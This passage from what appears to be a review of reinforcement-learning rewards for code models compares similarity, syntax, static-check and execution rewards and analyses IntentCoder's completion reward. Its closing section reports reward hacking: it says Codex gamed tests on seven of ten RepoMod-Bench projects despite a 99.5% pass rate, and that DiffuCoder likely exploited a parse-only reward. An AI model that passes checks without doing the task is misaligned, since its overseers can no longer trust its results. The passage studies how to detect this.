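| Format | An answer from which a script can extract code | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | Code that parses | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | Tokens and syntax tree like the reference's | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static checks | A high Pylint score for few likely errors and good style | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | The share of tests passed | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

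After training with the similarity reward, three of the four models solved fewer problems than before. The execution reward worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder, and static checks worked best for the other three. On the two left-to-right models, training with static checks took about half as long as training with execution. The test results are an independent measure of the static-check reward's effect because Pylint, which performs the checks, never runs the code.

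The syntax reward is the clearest example of a misleading training target. When DiffuCoder was rewarded only for producing code that parses, its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Code can parse and still do the wrong thing, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited this easy reward.

With similarity as the reward, DiffuCoder's score rose from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval but fell from 13.4% to 7.1% on LiveCodeBench. Testing on HumanEval alone could have led to the conclusion that the similarity reward improved the model.

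The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Qwen2.5-Coder trained on easy problems, the similarity reward raised its average by 0.7 points, almost as much as the execution reward did (0.8). On hard problems, the similarity reward lowered the average by 1.3 points, while the execution reward raised it by 1.5. A likely reason is that code resembling the solution to an easy problem is usually correct, but code resembling the solution to a hard problem fails more often.

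Most of these differences are small. Each run used a single random seed, and one HumanEval problem changes the score by 0.6 points, so Seed-Coder's results could easily be due to chance. The large drops for the diffusion models are less likely to be chance, but each also comes from a single run.

Writing code from a description also differs from translation, completion and summarisation. Correct answers vary more, so a similarity reward penalises more of them, and the harm may differ in size for the other tasks. Researchers still need to check a similarity reward with tests, at least for translation and for completions they can run. The study's findings do not apply directly to summaries, which have no tests.

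### Reinforcement learning for completion

Completion is the hardest of the three tasks for which to choose a reward. The target is often a fragment that cannot run by itself, so Masud and colleagues accept measures based on the reference. Dai and colleagues used such a reward to train IntentCoder, which completes single lines using context from other files in a project:

```
reward = (1 + identifier match) × edit similarity + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × length
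```

Identifier match is the F1 score for names, the format term requires the answer to follow a set layout, and the length term is 1 if the answer is exactly one line. A perfect answer scores 2.3. The earlier mistake, calling `processData` where the project needs `processPurchase`, scores about 1.62, or 70% of the maximum. If the other outputs in the group resemble the reference less, training makes the model more likely to generate the wrong function call.

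Dai and colleagues argue that names matter here because the line has to use functions and variables that exist in the project, and a different name usually refers to a different thing. This is a good reason to reward the right names, and multiplying the two parts penalises a wrong name more than adding them would. But it does not help a correct line that reaches the same result in a different way.

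The training set had 32,000 examples derived from RepoBench, and the test set had 3,000 lines each of Java and Python. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Java: exact match | Java: edit similarity | Python: exact match | Python: edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.80 | 62.77 | 19.97 | 52.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.43 | 74.77 | 31.53 | 66.61 |
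| GRPO, rewarding exact match | 37.50 | 73.49 | 35.13 | 68.71 |
| IntentCoder | 42.47 | 77.52 | 35.93 | 71.58 |

IntentCoder's exact match is about 16 points above the untrained model's in both languages, but ordinary fine-tuning provides more than two thirds of that gain. Part of any gain over the untrained model probably comes from learning to stop after one line, since Dai and colleagues observed that models often kept writing. Compared with GRPO using exact match as the reward, IntentCoder scored 5.0 points higher on exact match in Java but only 0.8 higher in Python, or 24 lines out of 3,000. In Python it also scored 2.9 points higher on edit similarity, which was part of its reward. IntentCoder also changes which tokens training emphasises, so the reward alone may not explain these differences.

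None of the evaluation measures was independent of the reward. Besides exact match and edit similarity, Dai and colleagues report four scores for matching names. Edit similarity and the F1 score for names were part of the reward, and the others compare the output with the same reference line. The researchers did not run any of the completed code.

The best evidence for IntentCoder comes from CrossCodeEval, a benchmark it was not trained on. With the better of two retrievers, exact match in Java was 15.71% before training, 20.35% after supervised fine-tuning and 26.79% for IntentCoder. The model had therefore learned more than patterns specific to RepoBench's projects. It is still unknown whether more of its completions work, because exact match does not count correct lines that differ from the reference.

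Dai and colleagues decided against execution as a reward because building and testing large projects can take minutes or hours, and training requires scoring six outputs for every example. That is reasonable for training, but an evaluation needs far fewer runs. Running the tests in ExecRepoBench, for example, could have shown whether the higher similarity came with more working code.

### Passing tests without solving the task

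When a model is rewarded for passing tests, training makes any output that passes more likely, including output that does not do the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. The equivalent under a similarity reward is imitating the reference's style, but exploiting tests can be harder to notice because a passed test looks like direct proof of success.

Agents sometimes do this even when they cannot see the tests. Codex did so on seven of the ten projects in the early trial of RepoMod-Bench, which could not be detected from its 99.5% pass rate. The trial was too small to estimate how often agents do this in general.

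An independent check on an execution reward therefore has to include reading a sample of the passing outputs as well as running tests not used in training. Masud and colleagues also recommend tracking the reward and a separate measure of accuracy throughout training. If the reward keeps rising after accuracy levels off, the later gains probably come from exploiting the reward.
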